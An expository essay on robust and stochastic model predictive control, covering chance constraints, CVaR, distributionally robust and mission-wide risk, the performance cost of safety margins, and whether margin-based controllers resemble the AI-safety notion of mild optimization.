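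Suppose that in the running example the controller makes no correction for two steps, so two disturbances add up. Their combined standard deviation is 0.28, and the 5% level allows a predicted state of 9.53. If the first disturbance is +0.3, the prediction rises to 9.83 and the chance of a violation on the second step rises to 20%. If it is −0.3, the chance drops below 0.01%. The average over all first disturbances is still 5%, but the new planning problem requires a chance of at most 5% starting from the state that actually occurred. After a disturbance of +0.3, the old plan no longer meets that requirement and the controller has to find a better one. If the input is already at its limit, there may be none.

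If the noise is bounded, the planner can treat every disturbance before the last as a worst case and only the last as random, so the required probability holds from every state that can occur. Lorenzen and colleagues loosen this requirement. They add a constraint on the first step to guarantee that some feasible plan will exist, and let the designer choose how likely the old plan is to remain usable.

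Normally distributed noise is unbounded. In the example with the limit at 9.67, a disturbance above 1 puts the state above 10.67, and no allowed input can bring it back to 9.67 in one step. A disturbance that large is a five-sigma event, which occurs about once in 3.5 million steps, or once in forty days at one step per second. The tube controller from the previous section would have no feasible plan whenever x was above 10, which would happen much sooner, after about 160 steps on average. *Measured-state conditioned recursive feasibility for stochastic model predictive control* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2024) notes that unbounded noise will almost surely drive the state out of any bounded region eventually.

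One response is a recovery rule for such moments. At x = 10.9, the controller's best option is u = −1, which gives a predicted next state of 9.9 and a 31% chance of exceeding the limit. No controller could achieve 5% from there, so a recovery scheme has to relax the constraint for a while. The difficult part is proving that the original probability still holds for the system over time. Hewing (2020), in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, claims the first such proof for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Fiacchini and colleagues instead enlarge the limits by whatever factor the current state requires. They prove that, in expectation, the next step needs no enlargement if the current one needs none, and a smaller enlargement otherwise.

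*Indirect feedback*, the scheme of Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, avoids the infeasibility. The controller carries the nominal state z forward from its previous plan instead of resetting it to fit the latest measurement. The tightened limits apply only to z, and the measured state affects only the objective, so a large disturbance cannot make the shifted plan infeasible. The error equation is the same as in tube MPC, so the engineer can calculate the error's distribution for every future step before the system starts.

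The resulting probability applies at time zero, before any disturbance has occurred. Fiacchini and colleagues object that the constraint can therefore count as satisfied when the real state is already over the limit, even though the problem would be infeasible if the controller started from that state.

The alternative, *direct feedback*, requires the constraint to hold with the stated probability from each newly measured state, which can be far stricter than intended. In *Indirect and Direct Feedback in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Hewing and Zeilinger simulated a system with five state variables 5,000 times over 200 steps, allowing a 16% chance of violation at each step. They chose the limit so that the optimal unconstrained controller would just meet it.

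| Controller | Average cost | Highest violation rate at any step | Number of very large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal unconstrained | 28.6 | 15% | 10 |
| Indirect feedback | 28.7 | 16% | 11 |
| Direct feedback | 30.0 | 0.02% | 183 |

The direct controller applied large inputs whenever a measured state made a violation more likely than 16%, which prevented nearly all the violations the engineer had allowed. The test problem favours indirect feedback because the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the constraint. In the running example, both controllers would violate the constraint on 5% of steps, because the reward always keeps the planned state at its limit.

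Recent work combines the two. The controller in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) starts from the measured state when that gives a feasible problem and falls back on the predicted state when it does not. (Sub-Gaussian noise has tails that shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution.)

Hard input limits cause a separate difficulty, because normally distributed noise can make the error arbitrarily large, and the correction Ke can then exceed those limits. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026), in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*, include the resulting input saturation in the error equation and compute probabilistic reachable sets that account for it. They prove recursive feasibility and satisfaction of the chance constraint using only the mean and variance of the noise. However,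 they assume that the system is stable without control, so that errors fade even while the input is stuck at its limit. The running example does not meet this assumption, because with u = 0 a past disturbance never fades.

### How far past the limit

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. At z = 9.67 with normal noise, the state exceeds 10 on 5% of steps, and when it is over, the average excess is 0.08. If the noise instead equals +5 on 5% of steps and −0.26 on the rest, the state still exceeds the limit on 5% of steps, but by 4.67. The constraint holds in both cases. An optimizer also won't favor smaller violations unless its cost function accounts for their size. Otherwise, if one plan exceeds the limit by 0.1 with probability 4%, and another exceeds it by 10 with the same probability but has slightly higher reward, the optimizer will choose the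 second.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) takes the size into account. It is the average of g(x) over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, and the constraint requires this average to be at most zero:

> CVaR(g) = min over t of { t + E[max(g − t, 0)]/ε } ≤ 0.

If the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is within the limit, then at most 5% of outcomes can exceed it, so the CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint. The CVaR constraint is also convex whenever g is convex in the plan, and many controllers use it for that reason alone. For normal noise at the 5% level, switching from the chance constraint to CVaR raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.06 standard deviations and lowers the tightened limit in the example from 9.67 to 9.59. For the noise that jumps to +5, the tightened limit falls to 5.

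A CVaR constraint still allows rare disasters, because it limits only the average of the worst outcomes. If it covers the worst 5%, an outcome 10 units over the limit is acceptable at a probability of 0.1%, as long as the other 4.9% average about 0.2 units below the limit.

CVaR is also useful when the distribution is uncertain. *Distributionally robust* MPC requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. If the set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, the result is again the Chebyshev-type margin. Another popular choice is a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains every distribution within some distance of the observed data, where distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) builds such a ball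 around recent disturbances and requires the worst CVaR within it to be at most zero.

A small radius can have a large effect. Suppose the data look exactly normal with standard deviation 0.2, and the radius is 0.01, so the true distribution may differ from the data by shifting the probability an average distance of up to 0.01. The worst case leaves the lower 95% alone and moves only the top 5%, by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The CVaR margin grows from 0.41 to 0.61, and the limit drops to 9.39. The guarantee depends on the true distribution lying within the chosen radius, and Chen and Doerschel still assume that all disturbances lie in some bounded set.

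*Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (Zheng, Huang and Zhu, 2026) drops the bounded set and allows the mean and variance to change over time. Its controller replaces the state limits with a penalty in the objective, proportional to the size of each violation, and minimizes the worst-case expected total over a Wasserstein ball of probability distributions. The problem then always has a solution, as with softened constraints in ordinary MPC, but the engineer sets a penalty weight instead of a maximum probability of violation.

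### Risk over a long time

A small risk at every step becomes a large one if the system runs long enough. At 9.44, where the chance of a violation is 0.25% per step, the system is more likely than not to have violated the constraint at least once after about 270 steps.

Replanning can hide accumulated risk. A controller with a joint 5% constraint over a 20-step horizon makes a new plan at every step, and each plan is allowed a 5% chance of violation regardless of the risk already taken. The constraint therefore limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk over the system's operation.

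A *mission-wide* constraint limits the probability of any violation during an operation of fixed length. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021), the controller tracks the remaining probability of success, which stays constant in expectation. For a 20-step mission at 9.44, this probability starts at 95%. It rises to about 97.5% after ten safe steps and falls to zero after a violation, because the mission as a whole can no longer be safe. The probability of ten safe steps is also about 97.5%, so the average remains 95%. After the first violation, the constraint no longer restrains the controller, and the engineer has to decide separately what the controller should do.

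If a system runs indefinitely with normal, independent noise, no fixed margin keeps the total risk below 100%. The engineer can reduce the permitted risk at each step so that the risks over all steps add up to 5%, but then the margin grows without bound. If the permitted risk falls with the square of the step number, for example, the margin reaches 1.5 after a million steps. A system that also has a lower limit would eventually have no allowed values left between the two limits.

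Discounting avoids this by giving less weight to later violations. In *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon multiply the violation probability at step k by the k-th power of a factor below 1 and limit the sum over all steps. This gives recursive feasibility without assuming that the noise is bounded. But with a factor of 0.95, a violation at step 100 counts for 0.6% of one at the start, and a limit of 1 on the sum permits a 5% risk at every step forever. The constraint is mathematically sound and suits cases where the near future matters more, but it does not make the system safe in the long run.

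With longer operation, the result also depends more on the engineer's assumptions about rare disturbances. The table gives the margins in the running example, computed using Boole's inequality with equal shares, and the number of samples the scenario formula requires when β is one in a million.

| Requirement | Risk per step | Margin if w is normal | Margin if only mean and σ are known | Samples required |
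|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on each step | 5% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 593 |
| 5% over 20 steps | 0.25% | 0.56 | 4.0 | 11,853 |
| 5% over a million steps | 0.000005% | 1.07 | 894 | 593 million |

A million steps take less than twelve days at one step per second. If the noise is normal, a margin of only 1.07 is enough for that many steps, because the distribution's tail is so thin. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the margin has to be more than 800 times as large, which is useless for a limit of 10. An engineer who plans with 1.07 is assuming that the noise is normal even beyond five standard deviations, and a record of a few thousand disturbances will almost never contain one that large.

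## How much performance does the margin cost?

In the running example, the tube controller rests at 9.5 where the nominal controller rests at 10, so it collects 5% less reward per step. This loss occurs only near the limit. With normally distributed noise, a chance-constrained controller with a 5% risk level loses 3.3%.

For small margins, the lost reward is the size of the margin times the *shadow price* of the limit, which is the reward gained by relaxing the limit by one unit. The shadow price is 1 here because the reward equals x. A limit that the plan never reaches has a shadow price of zero, so adding a margin there doesn't reduce the reward until the margin is large enough to constrain the plan.

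### Protecting against less than the worst case

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim studied this trade-off for linear programs, where a plan x₁, …, xₙ must satisfy

> a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

and each coefficient aⱼ may differ from its nominal value by up to dⱼ. An older method, which Soyster published in 1973, assumes that every coefficient takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose an *uncertainty budget* Γ instead. The plan must satisfy the constraint whenever at most Γ of the coefficients are at their worst, so the margin is the sum of the Γ largest terms dⱼ|xⱼ|. With Γ = 0 there is no margin, and with Γ = n the method is the same as Soyster's. The problem remains a linear program.

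If more than Γ coefficients are wrong, the constraint may still hold because the errors can offset one another. For independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, the probability of a violation is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n). The budget needed for a given risk therefore grows roughly with √n, while the budget needed to cover the worst case grows with n.

"The Price of Robustness" (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) includes a knapsack problem with 200 items, each of which may weigh up to 10% more or less than expected. Guarding against every packed item being heavier than expected lowers the value of the best load by 5.5%. Guarding against only about 37 such items lowers it by 1.5% and keeps the probability of an overload below 0.6%.

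These savings require many independent errors. If the scale that weighed the items reads 10% too low, all 200 errors have the same sign and the plan with the smaller margin is overloaded. The running example has no such savings either, because the feedback cancels old errors and leaves only one disturbance to protect against.

### Energy and comfort in buildings

In *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts*, Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012) measured how much a margin reduces performance in simulated buildings. Their controllers operate a room's blinds, lighting, heating, cooling and ventilation, and try to use little energy while keeping the temperature within comfort limits. The main uncertainty is the weather. A European standard allows occasional violations of the limits, by the study's estimate about 70 kelvin-hours a year (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside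 the limits for one hour).

The study compares four ways of running the building:

- Rule-based control, the usual practice, follows fixed if-then rules.
- Deterministic MPC plans as if the weather forecast were correct, so it is a nominal controller.
- Stochastic MPC models the forecast errors as Gaussian and applies the comfort limits as chance constraints.
- The performance bound is the result of planning with perfect knowledge of the weather, which no real controller has.

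The first comparison, between the rules and the performance bound, covered 1,280 combinations of building, equipment and location. In 52 of them, the rules broke the comfort limits very badly. In more than half of the rest, the rules used over 40% more energy than the bound, so there was a lot of energy to save.

Deterministic MPC did not achieve this saving with acceptable comfort. In the 18 cases chosen for closer study, it typically violated the comfort limits more than the rules did, and it exceeded the 70 kelvin-hours more clearly. Oldewurtel and colleagues ran the slower stochastic controller on only six of these cases. In all six, it stayed below 70 kelvin-hours and used less energy than the rules. Its energy use was about the same as deterministic MPC's or lower.

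A controller with a margin used no more energy than one without. Oldewurtel and colleagues credit the stochastic controller's use of information about forecast errors. One possible reason is that late corrections take more energy. Blinds and cooling towers use little energy but need planning ahead, while chillers and boilers can respond later but use more.

Once the controller had a margin, further protection did require more energy. For one building in Lugano, lowering the risk level enough to reduce violations from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours increased energy use by 10%. Energy use also depended on the quality of the forecast. It rose clearly in all six cases when the controller used the last 24 hours of weather as its forecast instead of the weather service's prediction.

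As in tube MPC, the predictions include future corrections. Without these corrections, the margin would grow quickly with the length of the forecast and keep the temperature far from the limits, which would use a lot of energy.

The results favour stochastic MPC, but the test was fairly easy for it. The simulations covered one year of weather, assumed that the controller knew the occupancy in advance, and gave it exact measurements of every state. The deterministic controller also had no margin, although the paper says that engineers often tighten such a controller's limits by hand, which can work when the errors are small. The study therefore supports having some margin over having none, but does not establish that a calculated margin beats a hand-tuned one.

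### When the model comes from data

A margin can also protect against errors in an estimated model. The theory is clearest for linear-quadratic control without constraints, where the engineer must estimate the matrices A and B from experiments. Here ε is a bound on the estimation error in each matrix, not a risk level.

*Certainty equivalence* means designing the controller as if the estimates were exact. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) propose a robust alternative: estimate the model, bound the estimation error, and design a controller that works for every model within that bound. They proved that the loss in performance, compared with the best controller for the true system, is at most proportional to the estimation error when that error is small. The error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number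 of experiments, so four times as much data halves the bound on the loss.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that when the model's error ε is small enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to ε². The reason is again that the cost is flat around its minimum, and an error of ε changes the control rule by only about ε. Four times as much data then cuts the bound to a quarter.

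A one-number system shows both the small loss and the point where it stops being small. Take x⁺ = 2x + bu + w, with the aim of keeping the average of x² low and no charge for using the input. If the model has b = 1, the certainty-equivalent rule is u = −2x, which should cancel the old state completely. If the true value is b = 1 + ε, the result is

> x⁺ = −2εx + w,

and the average of x² is 1/(1 − 4ε²) times its minimum. An error of 5% in b raises the cost by 1%, and an error of 10% raises it by 4%. At 40% the cost is nearly three times the minimum, and at 50% it grows without bound.

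Mania and colleagues point out that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller estimation error for certainty equivalence than for the robust design. Their upper bound on the performance loss also contains the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices, whereas the corresponding robust bound contains only its square. If that number is 3, the two factors are about 14 million and 9. Because these are upper bounds, they do not show how much performance either controller loses in practice. But in a simulation by Dean and colleagues, controllers that ignored the model error were frequently unstable even with plenty of data.

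Later work showed that robust design does not require the linear loss in the earlier result. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that a robust controller's extra cost can shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments, which is the same rate as for certainty equivalence. Their controller minimizes the largest gap, across the models in the set, between its own cost and the best possible cost for that model, instead of minimizing the worst cost itself.

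The two bounds still differ in their constants. The certainty-equivalent bound adds up the effects of errors in the different parameters, while the robust bound treats every parameter as if its error were the most damaging one. Fujinami and colleagues think this difference is unavoidable, and their experiments support this, but they have no proof. The robust bound can, however, apply after far fewer experiments.

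They also analysed *domain randomization*, a method common in robotics that minimizes the average cost over many plausible models. With a suitable choice of models, it matches certainty equivalence when data are plentiful. In their simulations, the amount of data it needed to work fell between the amounts the other two methods needed. It is also easier to compute than their robust controller.

Another option is a margin that stops affecting the design when the model is accurate. Dean and colleagues had a second robust design that required only stability for every plausible model, with no guarantee about performance. Mania and colleagues explain that once the estimation error is small, this requirement no longer restricts the design, and the result is effectively the certainty-equivalent controller.

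The performance lost to robustness also depends on the system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on this loss. The loss is small if the system is uniformly easy to control, and large if, under feedback, disturbances can easily push the system in some particular direction.

Average performance can hide part of the margin's benefit. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) compares a nominal controller with one designed for a range of noise distributions, using 500 simulated runs of an inverted pendulum for each setting. The nominal controller could do better when its noise model was right, but the robust one consistently avoided the worst runs.

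For unconstrained problems, there is little reason to keep a margin once the model is accurate. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) describes certainty equivalence as optimal, up to a constant factor, for almost every set of experiments. But this theory doesn't include limits on the state. If the best plan lies on a limit, a model error of size ε can cause a violation of about that size, and a margin that prevents it reduces the reward by a similar amount. More data shrinks both at the same rate, so whether the margin is worth having depends on how much worse a violation is than the lost reward.

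### When the margin leaves no options

A margin can also make every plan infeasible. Suppose a robot has to pass between two people standing 3 metres apart, and it needs a gap of 1 metre. If each person might move towards the gap at up to 0.25 metres per second, the gap that is certain to be free shrinks by 0.5 metres per second. A robot that needs more than 4 seconds to get there has no safe plan, however likely the people are to stand still.

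*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner judges every path through a dense crowd unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Better predictions of each person's movements shrink the margin, but Trautman and Krause argued that this is not enough. If people walk closer together than the robot's width, the robot has no path through them, even with perfect predictions of where they would go if it were not there.

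People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and gave low probability to combinations of paths that come too close together. The robot can then plan to use a gap that does not exist yet, expecting people to move aside as it approaches. They tested the method on recorded pedestrian movements.

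This solves a problem that a smaller margin cannot. The robot no longer needs to leave room for everything a person might do, but its safety now depends on people cooperating as the model predicts, and someone looking at a phone may not cooperate.

In other cases, the margin is too large because the engineer has used one bound everywhere. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *State-dependent dynamic tube MPC*, let the bound depend on the state. They apply this to search-and-rescue robots, which rough ground can push off course. Suppose a robot has 0.3 metres to spare on each side of a corridor, and the ground can push it sideways by 0.2 metres for every metre per second of speed. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, it needs a margin of 0.4 metres. An ordinary tube uses that margin at every speed, so the robot can't use the corridor. With a state-dependent bound, the margin at 1 metre per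 second is only 0.2 metres, so the robot can pass safely by taking twice as long.

The optimizer can find such a plan only if it accounts for how slowing down shrinks the tube. Surma and Jamshidnejad therefore include the size of the tube in the optimization. They predict the disturbance bound with a fuzzy model, which combines if-then rules from experts with data. The resulting tube always lies inside the fixed one. In their simulations, the controller found feasible plans in more cases than ordinary tube MPC and achieved better values of the objective. It needs more computation while running, and its guarantee fails if the learned bound is too small in some state.

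### Why industry often plans without a tube

Most commercial controllers do not use these methods. Oldewurtel and colleagues wrote in 2012 that virtually all commercial applications of MPC used the deterministic version. Engineers soften its constraints so that the optimizer always returns an input, and choose the penalties so that the least important limits are violated first. They do not need a disturbance set W, and they can tighten a limit by hand if the plant crosses it too often.

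This can be reasonable if a violation costs money but does no lasting harm. In the running example, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2, suppose that each unit above 10 reduces the reward by p. Raising the planned state z slightly adds one unit of reward per unit of z, but subtracts p units per unit of z whenever the real state is over the limit. At the best z, the gain equals the expected loss, so the probability of a violation is 1/p.

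| Cost per unit over the limit | Best planned state | Steps over the limit | Net reward at the best state | Net reward when planning at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 9.84 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 9.83 | 20% | 9.72 | 9.60 |
| 20 | 9.67 | 5% | 9.59 | 8.40 |
| 1,000 | 9.38 | 0.1% | 9.33 | −69.8 |

At a cost of 2, the nominal plan is exactly right. At 5, ignoring the noise loses about 1% of the net reward, which may not justify a more complicated controller. At 1,000, ignoring the noise is disastrous. An ordinary softened problem does not produce these margins, because its penalty is zero for a nominal plan at z = 10.

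A margin that is too small also loses more reward than one that is too large. At a cost of 20, the worst-case limit of 9.5 gives a net reward of 9.49, which is 0.1 less than the best choice, while having no margin gives 1.2 less.

Nominal MPC also has some robustness of its own, because it measures the state and plans again. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x, with a target at zero. If the model is exact and the usual stability conditions hold, V falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. A disturbance moves the next state and can raise V, but if V changes by at most L per unit of state, the increase is at most L|w|:

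> V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u) + L|w|.

V therefore keeps falling as long as the step cost is greater than L|w|. The state ends up near the target, and closer when the disturbances are smaller. Control engineers call this *inherent robustness*. The engineer can design the controller without knowing the size of w, but the argument works only for disturbances small enough to keep the state where the planning problem has a solution.

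The argument can fail if V is discontinuous. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, constructed systems in which nominal MPC is stable without disturbances but loses that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. Inherent robustness also keeps the state only close to a target, not within limits, so it does not prevent the violations in the running example.

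David Mayne, who helped develop the standard tube method, questioned the direction of the field in *Robust and stochastic model predictive control: Are we going in the right direction?* (2016). He looked at the research from the point of view of the process industries, the largest users of MPC, and suggested that some proposals were too complex and needed too much computation to be useful there. He called for research on methods that are easier to apply.

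His criticism applies more to some margins than to others. A controller that optimizes its feedback, tube and risk allocation at every step needs much more computation than a nominal one, while a fixed tube for a linear system needs little extra. The main work for a fixed tube is finding a defensible W, which takes experiments and expert time for each plant. That work is easier to justify for an aircraft or a reactor with a hard safety limit than for an office that may sometimes be a degree too warm.

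## Is a controller with margin a mild optimizer?

Robust MPC looks like an early but only partial example of what AI safety researchers call *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal only to an adequate degree. A controller with a margin is similar in that it collects less reward than it could according to its model. But it still searches for the best plan, even though the margin changes which plan that is.

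### One pink car

The standard description is *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment. In its example, somebody asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A maximizer may never stop, because it can always use more resources to raise its score slightly. A mild optimizer "isn't driven to max out the twentieth decimal place", so it paints the car and stops.

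Mildness differs from *low impact*, which means changing little in the world apart from the task. An AI could paint a car while trying as hard as possible to reduce its side effects to zero. That is also extreme optimization, applied to the measure of side effects, and a hard search may well exploit even a small flaw in that measure. Arbital recommends combining the two, so that the AI gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

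Mildness also differs from *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Although one pink car is enough, the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If it maximizes expected utility, it will use up more of the world to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

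A better rule accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95, which includes an ordinary paint job. But it also accepts a plan with a success probability of 0.99999999, whatever that plan does to the surroundings, and a plan to build a maximizer and give it the job. Arbital concludes that satisficing permits mildness but does not ensure it. Its example of progress is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-ranked portion of a range of ordinary actions.

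The pink car suggests three tests for a controller:

- Does it stop when the result is good enough, even if a better one is available?
- Does it avoid extreme solutions, including in respects that nobody listed?
- Does it refrain from creating a stronger optimizer, or turning into one?

### The case for calling robust MPC mild

The tube controller gives up attainable reward, since it rests at 9.5 in the running example instead of 10.

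A controller with margin also stays away from the edge of what its model allows, and the nonlinear controller of Köhler and colleagues avoids regions where the model is unreliable even when no limit is near.

Finally, it keeps some of its actions in reserve for corrections, half of the input range in the example.

These similarities matter because, according to Arbital, very powerful optimization puts stress on every weakness in a system, and mildness might relieve some of that stress. A margin does relieve it at the limits the engineer wrote down.

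### The case against

The lost reward is a weak argument that the controller is a mild optimizer, because 9.5 is the highest value that any controller could safely aim for. Similarly, a driver who does exactly 50 wherever the speed limit is 50 may still want to go faster.

The margin depends on the disturbances, not on how much reward is needed, so a plant that needs only 7 degrees on this scale still gets 9.5. With a perfect model, the controller would go to 10 like a nominal one, whereas a mild optimizer that paints one car is supposed to stop even if it understands paint perfectly.

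A controller with margin stays away from the original limits, but its plan can still lie at the edge of the tightened ones. When the reward and the limits are linear and the permitted plans form a bounded set, some best plan lies at a corner of that set. Tightening the limits moves the corners inwards, and the optimizer then goes to one of the new corners.

The reserve also restrains the controller less than it appears to, because the real system still receives its full input until it is within one step of 9.5.

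The larger problem is that the controller can still push variables without a safety limit of their own to extremes. Suppose the reactor has a second input c, the flow of an additive, which the pump can set anywhere from 0 to 100. Each unit of flow adds 0.001 to the reward. High flow also wears out a seal, but neither the reward nor the constraints include this wear. The controller sets c to 100 and gains 0.1, about 1% of its reward. If the pump could reach 1,000, the controller would set c to 1,000. The margin on x does not prevent this, because the temperature stays safely below 10 throughout.

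An engineer who notices the worn seal can add a limit on c, but any other omissions remain. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a list of proposals for restraining AI systems, suggests the more general approach of detecting variables that the goal does not account for and that the AI is setting to extreme values. Ordinary robust MPC has no such detector. Its disturbance set describes errors in the model's variables, and the seal is not one of those variables.

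Another proposal on the list is to offer the AI hypothetical destructive powers that carry no penalty, and see whether it would use them. We can try a harmless version on the running example by raising the input limit from 1 to 100. The controller then jumps from 0 to 9.5 in a single step, however much thermal shock that causes. The margin does not limit how fast the controller moves, so the engineer would have to penalize or limit sudden changes separately.

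An ordinary MPC controller passes the test of not creating stronger optimizers, but only because it has no means of creating them. It runs a fixed algorithm, and its outputs are valve positions and voltages. The result would be different if the controller could change its own design. For example, if the width of the tube were a decision variable that could take any value between 0 and 0.5, the optimizer would choose 0, because that raises the planning limit to 10. Engineers who let the optimizer adjust the tube therefore preserve the margin by adding constraints that tie the tube's width to W and that the optimizer cannot change.

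### Controllers that can finish

All of this used a reward equal to x, which has no natural end. Many industrial controllers have a different objective, *tracking*, which means holding the system at a *set-point*, a target value that someone or something else has chosen. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller write in their survey, *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, that the vast majority of results on the stability and robustness of MPC concern tracking. The usual assumption is that the cost is zero at the set-point and grows with the distance from it.

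*Economic MPC* drops that assumption and puts profit, energy use or another economic quantity directly into the objective. *Economically Optimizing Model Predictive Control*, by Amrit and Rawlings, describes the primary goal of a process plant as maximizing its profit at all times.

The difference shows when the limit changes. Let a tracking controller have a set-point of 8 in the running example, and give both controllers the same margin of 0.5:

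| Limit on x | Where the tracking plan rests | Where the economic plan rests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 99.5 |
| None | 8 | Nowhere, x keeps rising |

The tracking controller stops because it has reached its goal, while the economic one stops because a constraint is in the way.

Tube MPC makes the tracking controller milder still. If the measured state is anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5, the optimizer can set the nominal state to exactly 8 and plan an input of zero. This plan brings the objective to zero, its minimum, so the optimizer treats every state in this band as good enough. The fixed feedback rule still steers the next state towards 8, but it does so without searching.

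This also avoids the problem with the 0.999 and 0.9999 probabilities. In the nominal plan, the system reaches the set-point with certainty, so there is no uncertainty left to reduce. If the controller instead minimized the *expected* squared distance from 8, disturbances would keep that value above zero, and any action that reduced them would lower it. The simpler planner is milder here because its objective leaves out the uncertainty.

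A tracking controller can still push quantities to extremes if its designers left them out of the objective. If a window is open in winter, a controller with a set-point of 21 degrees may run the heating at full power all day. Engineers usually add a penalty on control input, which helps limit heating power but doesn't limit quantities outside the model.

Judging whether a controller is a mild optimizer also requires looking at the whole system, including whatever sets the controller's targets. Faulwasser and colleagues describe the classical arrangement as a pyramid, in which a higher layer called *real-time optimization* calculates the most profitable targets and passes them down to the MPC layer. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, note that this upper layer often pushes the desired operating point to the boundary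 of the permitted inputs. The MPC layer may only hold the plant at its set-point, but the system as a whole is still maximizing profit.

### Objectives without a resting point

An economic controller may not settle into a steady state. Suppose a tank receives one unit of raw material per step, and the controller decides how much to use, from 0 to 2 units. The yield is the square of the amount used, because the reaction runs better at high concentration. Using 1 unit on every step keeps the tank level constant and yields 1 per step. Alternating between 0 and 2 units uses the same amount of material on average but yields 4 on every second step, an average of 2 per step, so the best policy is to keep alternating.

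Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, accept this behaviour for some systems, such as chemical reactors, but consider it undesirable for others. They propose ways of forcing the controller to settle, which reduces long-run performance somewhat. This is closer to mildness than a margin is, because an engineer chooses steady operation over the last bit of profit. The controller then maximizes profit among the plans that settle.

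Other economic controllers settle without being forced. In their lecture slides, Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, say that a system is *optimally operated at steady state* if no permitted behaviour has a lower average cost in the long run than the best constant one. A condition called *strict dissipativity* guarantees this. It requires a function λ(x) ≥ 0 such that

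> λ(x⁺) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x_s, u_s) − α(distance from the steady state),

where (x_s, u_s) is the best steady state and α is positive everywhere except at distance zero. One can think of λ as a store. Whenever a step costs less than the steady state does, the right-hand side is negative and the store has to shrink by at least the amount saved. The store cannot fall below zero, so the savings cannot go on forever. The tank fails this condition because every cycle brings it back to the same level with an extra profit.

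A system that satisfies the condition comes to rest because no other behavior gives a better result in the long run, not because the controller stops at a result that is good enough.

### Plans that need not be the best

Suboptimal MPC, the closest thing to satisficing in mainstream MPC, began as a response to limited computing time. For nonlinear systems, the planning problem is usually non-convex, so the solver may not find the best plan before the next input is due. Older stability proofs assumed that it would. In *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) established mild conditions under which a controller stabilizes the system even if its plans are not optimal.

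Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, set out a procedure of this kind:

1. Shift the previous plan by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility. This is the *warm start*.
2. Let the solver try to improve the warm start for as long as there is time.
3. Use the improved plan, or the warm start itself if the solver finds nothing better.
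4. Apply the first input, measure the new state and repeat.

Without disturbances, the warm start has a lower cost than the old plan, by the same argument used to prove tube MPC stable. The total cost therefore falls at every step, even if the solver does not improve on the warm start.

Take the system x⁺ = x + u with a cost of x² + u² per step. The controller must bring x from 4 to 0 using inputs no larger than 1 in magnitude. Four inputs of −1 do this at a total cost of 34. A slower plan uses eight inputs of −0.5, at a total cost of 53. If the controller carries out the slower plan unchanged, the remaining cost falls from 53 to 36.75 after one step and 24.25 after two. The system reaches 0 in eight steps instead of four, and the stability argument holds equally well.

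A further technical condition requires that, near the target, the plan's cost be no more than the terminal cost of the current state. Without it, a controller already at the target, 0, could follow a feasible plan that moves to 1 and back. The terminal cost at the target is zero, so the condition rules out this detour.

Pannocchia and colleagues proved that suboptimal MPC has the same inherent robustness to small disturbances as optimal MPC. They called the result "somewhat surprising". Allan and colleagues later proved robustness without assuming that the optimal cost is a continuous function of the state. They also softened the state limits.

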